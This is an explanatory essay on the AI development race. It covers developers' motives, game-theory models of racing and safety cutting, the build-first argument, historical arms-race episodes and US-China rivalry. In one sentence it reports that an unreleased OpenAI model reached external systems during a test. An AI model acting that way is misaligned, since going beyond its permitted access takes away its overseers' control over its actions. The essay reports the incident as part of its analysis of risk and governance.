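# Competition in AI development and how to judge developers' motives

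## What is an AI race, and what is a developer's motive?

An AI race is a competition to build more capable artificial intelligence in which each developer gains from getting there before its rivals, and so has a reason to sacrifice care for speed. Companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time are called frontier developers. They commonly say that they want AI to benefit everyone, and that they must stay near the front to bring this about. A company that wanted only to dominate a very large market could say the same, and would often act the same, so arguments about the race tend to become arguments about motive.

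### Who competes, and for what

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the four biggest AI companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). Developers in China are some distance behind.

The commercial rewards of AI development are already large. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). In November it sold shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) described the sale as the largest such offering in history. The offering and a private sale to suppliers and partners together raised about $119.5 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate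 $119.5 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI, still private, had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. It reportedly raised new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

The same companies describe their product as dangerous. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It listed dangers including systems that act harmfully on their own and at scale, cyberattacks, misuse in biology, and a concentration of power and wealth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.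 Companies list every risk they can think of in a share prospectus, since leaving one out can bring a lawsuit, so the warning alone is weak evidence of worry. But in September 2026 the leaders of all four companies also publicly endorsed a slower pace of development, which no securities law required them to do.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory offers one explanation for why companies that fear a technology would hurry to build it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple model from the research organisation RAND. Two competitors each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less into reducing risk, without knowing the other's choice. The first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can substitute for human cognition on most economic and military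 tasks, receives a payoff A, and the other receives a payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents catastrophes such as new weapons of mass destruction or an AI system that nobody controls.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, arriving first is worth 10 and arriving second is worth 2. A developer that holds back while its rival races has a one in four chance of arriving first. A developer that races while its rival holds back therefore expects (0.75 × 10) + (0.25 × 2) = 8, minus the cost c. The table shows one developer's expected payoff in each situation, for a small and a larger catastrophe cost.

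| This developer | Its rival | Payoff if c = 1 (prisoner's dilemma) | Payoff if c = 3 (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 6 | 6 |
| races | holds back | 7 | 5 |
| holds back | races | 3 | 1 |
| races | races | 5 | 3 |

With the cost at 1, a developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival races. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 5, when they could each have had 6 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back does not help much, because each side would gain by breaking it.

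With the cost at 3, racing against a restrained rival yields only 5, while mutual restraint yields 6. Each side now prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, but still prefers to race if the other races, since 3 beats 1. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. An older name for it is the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while any one of them may leave to chase a hare. Doubt about the other side is the obstacle to restraint. With these payoffs, a developer should expect to do better by restraining itself only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

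An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma column, the only equilibrium is that both developers race. The stag hunt column has two equilibria, one where both race and one where both hold back. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma if the catastrophe cost, c, is below (0.5 − x)(A − B), and in a stag hunt if it is above. This expression is what a developer adds to its expected prize by racing against a restrained rival, here 0.25 × 8, or 2. The game depends on the catastrophe cost as the competitors perceive it, so a change in their view of the danger can change the game even if the technology stays the same.

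The table also contains an externality, which is a harm or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than the chooser. If both developers are holding back and one begins to race, its rival drops from 6 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma column. Two of those three points are a reduced chance of winning, which is ordinary competition. The third is the rival's share of the catastrophe risk. This is the hazard externality, the catastrophe risk that one developer's speed imposes on others.

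Most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not in the table. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing covers harm to shareholders at length and harm to everyone else only briefly. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so this imbalance is not evidence of unusual callousness, but it does show whose losses companies are expected to count in the financial system. Anthropic also warned, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses beyond what insurers and the company could pay.

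The model is deliberately simple. It has two identical competitors, and the full harm occurs even if only one of them races. In other formal models of a race, developers choose how much care to take, and some of the results are less obvious.

### Companies and states

Abraham and colleagues had countries in mind, mainly the United States and China, and assumed that governments guide how fast their companies develop AI. They also note that races among states, among firms and among researchers overlap.

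Companies compete for customers, staff and capital. A government can impose the same rule on all the companies in its country and punish those that break it. A fine for racing lowers the payoff from racing, which is the usual way to resolve a prisoner's dilemma. States compete for military advantage and political influence, and no higher authority can fine them. They have to rely on agreements that each can verify, or on fear of retaliation.

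The race between states also constrains the race between companies. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slowed further, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, used the rivalry with China to argue against slowing at all, as Berkowitz reported. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), lists domestic competition and profit as obstacles to a slowdown, along with the White House's wish not to lose the United States' edge over China. A company that has commercial reasons not to slow down will find the Chinese threat convenient to mention, though the threat may still be real.

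### What people mean by motive

People who argue about a developer's motive often mean different things by the word. Some mean its stated purpose. Anthropic's 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) found in the company's Delaware filings, committed it to develop advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, the purpose has become "the long-term benefit of humanity". These words have some legal force because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. But they are easy to write, and almost any business decision can be consistent with them.

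Others use "motive" to mean the incentives acting on the organisation. Anthropic has made nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, according to The Straits Times, and it can meet them only if revenue or investment keeps growing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Such incentives predict a good deal about how a developer will behave, but they are much the same for every frontier developer, so they do little to distinguish one from another.

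The most useful definition of a developer's motive is what it chooses when purpose and profit conflict. Usually they don't conflict, because a model that leaks customers' data or helps a thief is bad for both the public and sales, and a developer will fix it whatever its motive. Motives lead to different choices only when serving the public means giving up profit or market position. A benefit-driven developer is disposed to give them up, while one bent on market capture (gaining and keeping a dominant commercial position) is not, whatever its stated purpose.

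Such conflicts do occur. Anthropic refused to agree that the US government could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic thinks the dispute, which is still in the courts, may harm its reputation and sales. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test. The next month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety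 work to do.

Each of these choices had a downside for the company that made it, or looked likely to, but each could also be explained by self-interest. A principled refusal can please employees and other customers. A pause after a security failure protects the company as well as the public. OpenAI was also running a far larger operating loss than Anthropic, as EconoTimes noted, which gave it a separate reason to put off a share sale.

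Motives are usually mixed, and in this industry they are hard to separate even in principle. If a careful developer can do good only by leading the field, then revenue, computing power and market share become means to the public benefit, and pursuing them for that reason looks the same as pursuing them for their own sake. It may help to describe a developer's motive by how much profit it will give up for a given reduction in risk. A company might delay a release by a month for safety's sake but refuse to delay it by a year, and calling that company sincere or insincere would leave out most of this information.

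The people who control a company can also have different motives. Anthropic divides power among several groups. Its seven founders jointly own a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect and remove a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders vote on certain limited matters, and ordinary investors have one vote per share. Founders may care most about the mission, or about staying in control. Investors mostly want a return, though some have other interests too. Google, which bought shares in the private sale, also owns one of Anthropic's main rivals. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Many of them therefore had a financial interest in the company's success, yet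 an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning about the threat to humanity. A statement by the chief executive is evidence about the chief executive, and only indirectly about what the company will do after a board vote or a bad quarter.

### Does motive matter?

Outsiders see very little of what a frontier developer decides. They do not see how much computing power goes to safety research, or how the developer handles an ambiguous test result a week before a launch. Laws and contracts cover some of these decisions. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union, and it says that its internal practices go beyond what the law currently requires. A developer can generally drop a practice that the law does not require if it becomes expensive. Whether it does so depends on its disposition, which outsiders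 have to guess.

A developer's motive also affects the payoff table. A developer that cares only about its own losses may count the loss from a catastrophe as 1. One that also counts the harm to outsiders may put it at 3, which moves it from the prisoner's dilemma column to the stag hunt column. The self-interested developer races whatever its rival does. The benefit-driven developer would rather hold back, but if its rival is racing, it does better to race too, since a payoff of 3 beats 1. An observer who sees both companies racing therefore can't tell which motive each has. The difference would appear only if the other side stopped, because the benefit-driven developer would then stop too, while the self-interested one would keep racing. Both would welcome an agreement that bound everyone, since both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, but without enforcement only the benefit-driven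 developer would keep it.

Some critics think the search for motives is a distraction. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei believes what he says but argues that this settles very little. He thinks technology follows money and good intentions "are easily warped in utterly predictable ways". He points out that Amodei's worry did not stop Anthropic from going public, and that the measures Amodei proposes would benefit Anthropic. Karpf wants enforceable regulation, which would change what is profitable for every company, whatever its leaders believe.

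This argument is hard to fault as advice to lawmakers. Rules should work whether or not developers are sincere, and a regulator shouldn't relax because it trusts a founder, partly because the founder may leave. The argument is weaker as a claim that motive makes no difference. Rules take time to write and leave gaps. Until someone fills those gaps, a government choosing a supplier or a researcher choosing an employer still has to judge what a developer will do when nobody can check.

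## When is it right to build a dangerous technology first?

The build-first argument says that a dangerous technology is coming anyway, so a careful actor should build it before a careless one does. Physicists used it to justify work on the atomic bomb, and Sam Altman used it in 2015 to propose a new AI laboratory. It has four premises:

1. Someone will build the technology soon, whether or not we do.
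2. Who builds it first makes a large difference to how things turn out.
3. We are more careful than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. Our joining does not speed up the others, or make them more careless, by enough to cancel the gain.

The word "soon" matters because if the next builder is thirty years away, a careful actor can spend those years working on safety research or laws. The last premise is easy to overlook because people who join a race rarely think of themselves as one of its causes.

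### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 20% if a careless developer leads and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful developer stays out, a careless one is certain to lead. If the careful developer enters, it has a 40% chance of leading, and the risk falls by 4 percentage points to (0.4 × 10%) + (0.6 × 20%) = 16%.

But another competitor also shortens the schedule, which leaves every developer less time for safety work. If the shorter schedule adds 3 points, the total is 19%, and entering was still slightly better than staying out. If it adds 5 points, the total is 21%, and the careful developer has made things worse. The break-even point is 4 points. In general, entering lowers the risk only if

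(increase in the chance that a careful developer leads) × (careless leader's risk − careful leader's risk) > risk added by the shorter schedule.

The table starts from the version with 3 added points and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Risk if the careful developer stays out | Risk if it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 20% | 19% |
| The shorter schedule adds 5 points, not 3 | 20% | 21% |
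| The "careful" developer's own risk is 15%, not 10% | 20% | 21% |
| There is a one in four chance that nobody else would build it | 15% | 19% |
| Rivals copy its safety practices, and their risk falls to 17% | 20% | 17.2% |
| Rivals cut corners to keep up, and their risk rises to 25% | 20% | 22% |

Small errors can reverse the answer. A developer that overrates its care will enter believing it has lowered the risk to 19% when it has raised it to 21%. Outsiders should expect this error, because the developer is judging itself and has money and prestige at stake. The argument is even more sensitive to the claim that someone else would build the technology anyway. With the starting numbers, a 5% chance that nobody else would build it is enough to cancel the gain.

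The table counts only disasters, but some people want the technology sooner for its benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who gives such losses a lot of weight will accept some extra risk to get the technology earlier, so their break-even point is higher. But this is a reason to build AI quickly regardless of who else is building it, which makes it a different argument from the one for building first.

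### The atomic bomb and the missile gap

*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two cases in which intelligent, well-meaning people were sure that a rival was ahead of them. In the first, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilard believed he was racing Hitler. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American atomic programme.

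He was wrong about the race. Germany considered a crash programme and decided against it in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. Belfield estimates that the American project, which at its peak took 0.4% of national output, brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. The project also helped the next competitor, the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949, much sooner than it could have without spying on the Americans.

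Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. One reader who replied to the essay went further, arguing that scepticism is not obviously the right response when a rival's intentions are unknown, because one possible outcome in 1939 was a Nazi monopoly on the bomb. This objection is fair, since even a modest chance that someone terrible will lead the race can justify entering it, even if the race later turns out to be imaginary.

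The scientists' decision to keep working on the bomb is much harder to defend. They had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build one first, but by the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up trying. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who resigned over this, and he kept his reasons to himself under threat of deportation.

In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at RAND, where he worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer. He and his colleagues were preoccupied with the "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. A new intelligence estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. The government classified the estimate above top secret, which helped the myth persist, and the build-up continued. Ellsberg later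 wrote that he and his colleagues had worked "on a wrong problem" and made the world less safe.

Two cases chosen because they went wrong cannot show that most races are imaginary. Belfield mentions an error in the other direction, when the United States expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build its first bomb. He also told a critic that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale, not a survey. His modest advice is that anyone considering a sprint should first be highly confident that a rival is sprinting too, and should look for evidence in the rival's spending, its computing power and the movements of its researchers. The Rotblat episode suggests that people should also decide in advance what would make them stop.

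### From Google to OpenAI to Anthropic

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it was going to happen, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email came out through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. A month later, in an email printed in the same newsletter's *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals.

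The first email moves quickly from "nobody can stop this" to "we should do it first". The first statement may be true over a century, but the second holds only if Google was close to succeeding without competition and would have been a bad leader. Musk's worry, according to Tom's Hardware, was that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). That worry is about who would hold power and has little to do with carelessness. A new competitor can make a monopoly less likely even if it is no more careful than the incumbent, but it also shortens the schedule, which raises the risk of an accident. OpenAI still reasons partly in this way. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) listed preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition.

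OpenAI's Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, included a condition for stopping. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough. But it also worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

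This clause follows from the build-first argument. If the leader is already careful, a second careful developer gains little by overtaking it and mostly speeds up development. The clause's weakness was that OpenAI would decide which projects counted as value-aligned, and it left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. The promise was also easy to make in 2018, when the decision seemed far away.

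*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the new statement of principles OpenAI published in April, omits the promise, as Euronews (2026) pointed out. Altman instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promises to be open about how and why the company's principles change, but does not explain this omission. A reasonable case for it is that the clause was written for a situation in which one project pulled ahead, and with several developers close together, stepping aside for one of them might only help another. The text is also consistent with a less generous reading, that OpenAI dropped a demanding promise as the day when it might have to keep it came nearer.

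By then the build-first argument had produced another developer. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how researchers alarmed at the pace of OpenAI's progress had left to found Anthropic. Anthropic began partly out of distrust of OpenAI, which had itself begun partly out of distrust of Google.

The worked example shows how such a sequence can go wrong. After one careful developer enters, the risk is 19%. A second careful developer then joins and adds another 3 points by shortening the schedule further. The newcomer has a 40% chance of leading, the earlier entrant has 20%, and the careless rivals have the remaining 40%. The risk is now (0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 20%) + 6 points = 20%, the same as if neither careful developer had entered.

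The newcomer could still sincerely believe it had helped. If it thought the earlier entrant was careless, it would have estimated the risk at 23% before it joined and 22% afterwards. Each new company can therefore think it is making the world safer while the total risk goes up.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders also argued that a careful company could make the whole industry less risky than it would be without that company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and is not a fixed chance of disaster. He thought that rivals could adopt the safety techniques a careful company published. Its practices would attract talented people, and other companies would have to match those practices. Its published risk analyses would help the public oversee all developers.

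Amodei calls this the race to the top, and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". His main example is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

In the build-first argument, the careful developer helps only if it leads, while in the race to the top it also helps by making its rivals safer, as the table shows. If its example cuts the rivals' risk from 20% to 17%, it does good even if it never leads, as long as its presence adds less than 3 percentage points of risk by shortening the schedule. Whether safer practices spread this way is an empirical question.

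But in practice the two arguments overlap. Amodei concedes that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company" and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Anthropic therefore has a reason to seek the lead, so the drawback of a shorter schedule applies here too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in order to race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. Since Amodei accepts that the race to the top works to some extent from behind, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could get much of the benefit from second place.

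Their deeper disagreement is about how much care can achieve. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If the risk were 19% with a careful leader and 20% with a careless one, a careful developer with a 40% chance of leading would reduce the risk by only 0.4 percentage points, and rivals would have few useful safety practices to copy. The case for a careful developer depends on care greatly reducing the risk, and nobody has measured how much difference it makes for systems more capable than today's.

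Amodei also has a partial answer on acceleration. He argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels would be far more useful. On this view, a developer that speeds up the early stages and slows down later loses little safety. That may be right for technical research, but it is less convincing for laws and treaties, which take years to negotiate whatever the models can do. The argument also requires the later slowdown to happen, which under Amodei's own pacing plan depends on rivals and governments.

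### The argument about China

Amodei rejects a rush between companies but accepts a version of the build-first argument for states. He says stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The main danger in this argument is that such a state would use AI to dominate other countries and its own citizens, more than that it would handle the technology clumsily.

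Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case of this kind in June 2024. He argued that the United States should compete hard for "a healthy lead" so that it could later "cash in" part of that lead to take more time over safety. According to Transformer, he then launched a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. These investments give him a financial interest in the race, though he may have made them because he believed his argument.

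Some critics doubt that China is in this race. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The government has not made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies that say they are pursuing AGI, has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to a *New Yorker* report cited in the article, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

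Talk of a race can also help start one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. Transformer reports, for example, that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the opening line of the new US AI plan, which announced a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

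These critics face several objections. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba all say they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan includes exploring paths towards general AI. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that China is racing, but limit the claim to its public behaviour. The sceptical sources are less independent than they look, since the Transformer article grew out of a joint paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. The evidence is fairly good that the Chinese state had not begun a sprint to superintelligence, but it is a weaker guide to what China would do if it saw the United States about to succeed.

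*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. If so, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. An advantage that large would also require capabilities to jump very quickly, which is when developers are most likely to lose control. And whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end democracy in the United States if it won the race.

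Katzke and Futerman's argument most undermines the idea of a healthy lead. If the American lead is large and visible, China has a reason to strike. If China thinks it can still win, it has less reason to strike, but then the lead is too small to leave time for safety work. They conclude that the states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If building alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0, a state should hold back whenever it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. An agreement could then work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

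The attack on data centres is the most doubtful step. Rendall and colleagues note that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late, that strikes might not destroy a programme, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over apparently harmless research. They do not rule out an attack, particularly if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The situation is also a stag hunt only if both governments see the danger. A White House AI adviser has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and a government that expects no catastrophe, or is confident of controlling the technology, faces a prisoner's dilemma instead. Verification may also get harder. The largest data centres are easy to see today, but better algorithms could eventually let a state build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

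Katzke and Futerman also explain why a state might build despite all this. In their example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers China building superintelligence equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that puts national survival first will build. The break-even point is a 10% chance that China builds, so the decision depends on the kind of intelligence estimate that misled Szilard and Ellsberg.

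The case for building first also depends on treating Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction. Suppose China would also lose control one time in ten. Building then carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe for all humanity, and holding back carries a 2% chance. Given the same numbers, someone in a third country, or an American who thinks almost any regime is better than extinction, should prefer holding back.

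Someone who still fears a Chinese lead does not have to favour developing AI as fast as possible. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as controls on chip exports, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But a lead makes the world safer only if the country that holds it uses some of it to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do this, since it has called for global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

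## Why would a developer that wants safety cut it to win?

The case for building first assumes that a careful developer stays careful once it is in the race. In the worked example above, its entry did harm if its own risk was 15% instead of 10%. Game theorists have built several models of why a developer that fears a disaster might still lower its standards. In the simplest, each developer chooses its level of care once. Others, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let rivals respond to each other over time.

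### Racing to the precipice

Many later papers start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.

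A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. They are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins half the time. One team then considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε.

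1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing gains it se. The cut is therefore worth ε × se/µ.
3. Half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail. This costs it ε/2.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/2e. If µ/2e is 1 or more, both teams take full precautions.

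Suppose µ = 1, enmity is 0.8, and both teams begin with full precautions. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 through a better chance of winning, and reduces it by 0.005 through added risk. Both teams therefore keep cutting until safety falls to 0.625, where the chance of disaster is 37.5%. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.375, compared with 0.6 if both had kept full precautions. The teams create this risk even though each would prefer the other's success to a disaster.

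Enmity in this model measures how much a team loses when its rival succeeds, and it need not involve hatred. A company that wants the profits for itself has high enmity. A benefit-driven developer that trusted its rivals would have an enmity near 0 and would take full precautions. But if it believes a rival would use AI to seize power, as Musk feared Google would, it has about the same enmity as the greedy company and cuts safety just as far. This is a concern for the AI industry because its leading companies began partly out of distrust of one another.

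More teams usually means less safety. With n teams, safety falls to µ/ne. Each team wins only one time in n, so its carelessness is less likely to matter, but a small cut in safety still improves its chances of winning by as much as before. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to the example and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
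|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, enmity 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| Enmity is 0.4, not 0.8 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Five teams, not two | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| µ is 2, not 1 | 0% | 27% | 35% |

A higher µ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less, so the risk falls.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In every row of the table, the teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that knows only its own capability will take large risks if it is weak, since it is unlikely to win otherwise. In the two-team example, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one with a capability of 0.3 chooses only 0.17.

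When every team knows everything, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level of 0.5. The other team can overtake it by choosing just under 0.3, for a payoff of almost 0.3. If it values a safe win by the leader at 0.2, letting the leader win would give it only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it overtakes. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.25, which makes overtaking no longer worth the risk. A leader ahead by 0.8 or more could take full precautions.

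In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was roughly true that teams did not know their own capability, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers are probably between the last two columns, since they can test each other's released models but not the unreleased ones. The finding is also only about capabilities. A developer could disclose its safety practices without revealing how close it is to the next breakthrough, and nothing in the model is a reason to discourage that.

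Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the result about public information depends on how much luck affects the race. In their version, a higher score makes winning more likely but does not guarantee it. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. A team that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 98% of the time when it is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which the team with the higher score always wins.

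More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves a team's odds of winning by more. Luck makes the biggest difference to teams that know they are nearly tied, because cutting corners no longer decides which of them wins. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

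Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. The missile gap is their example of a dangerous race under private knowledge. South Africa hid its nuclear programme, built its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, without setting off a race. A few chosen cases cannot test the theory. Decisiveness is also hard to measure, but the early history of the atomic bomb gives some idea of what it means. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American effort grew enormously. If AI developers can reliably predict what they will gain from more computing power, their race looks more like the bomb effort in 1942 than in 1939.

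Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser can cause a disaster too, for example while testing its own system. Each team's precautions then protect both teams, and each does less than its share. In the worked example, the chance of disaster rises from 37.5% to 62.5% if the two teams' precautions count equally. This case is probably closer to the present, when several companies are training and testing powerful models at once.

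### Dividing an industry among more companies

A new competitor usually brings new money and staff, so it can be hard to tell whether the competition or the extra resources cause the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, consider an industry with a fixed pool of resources, where each company divides its share between speed and safety. If more companies share the same pool, more of it goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

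In their model, companies also keep racing once their number passes a critical level, even though building AGI has become a bad bet. Dziuda explained in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

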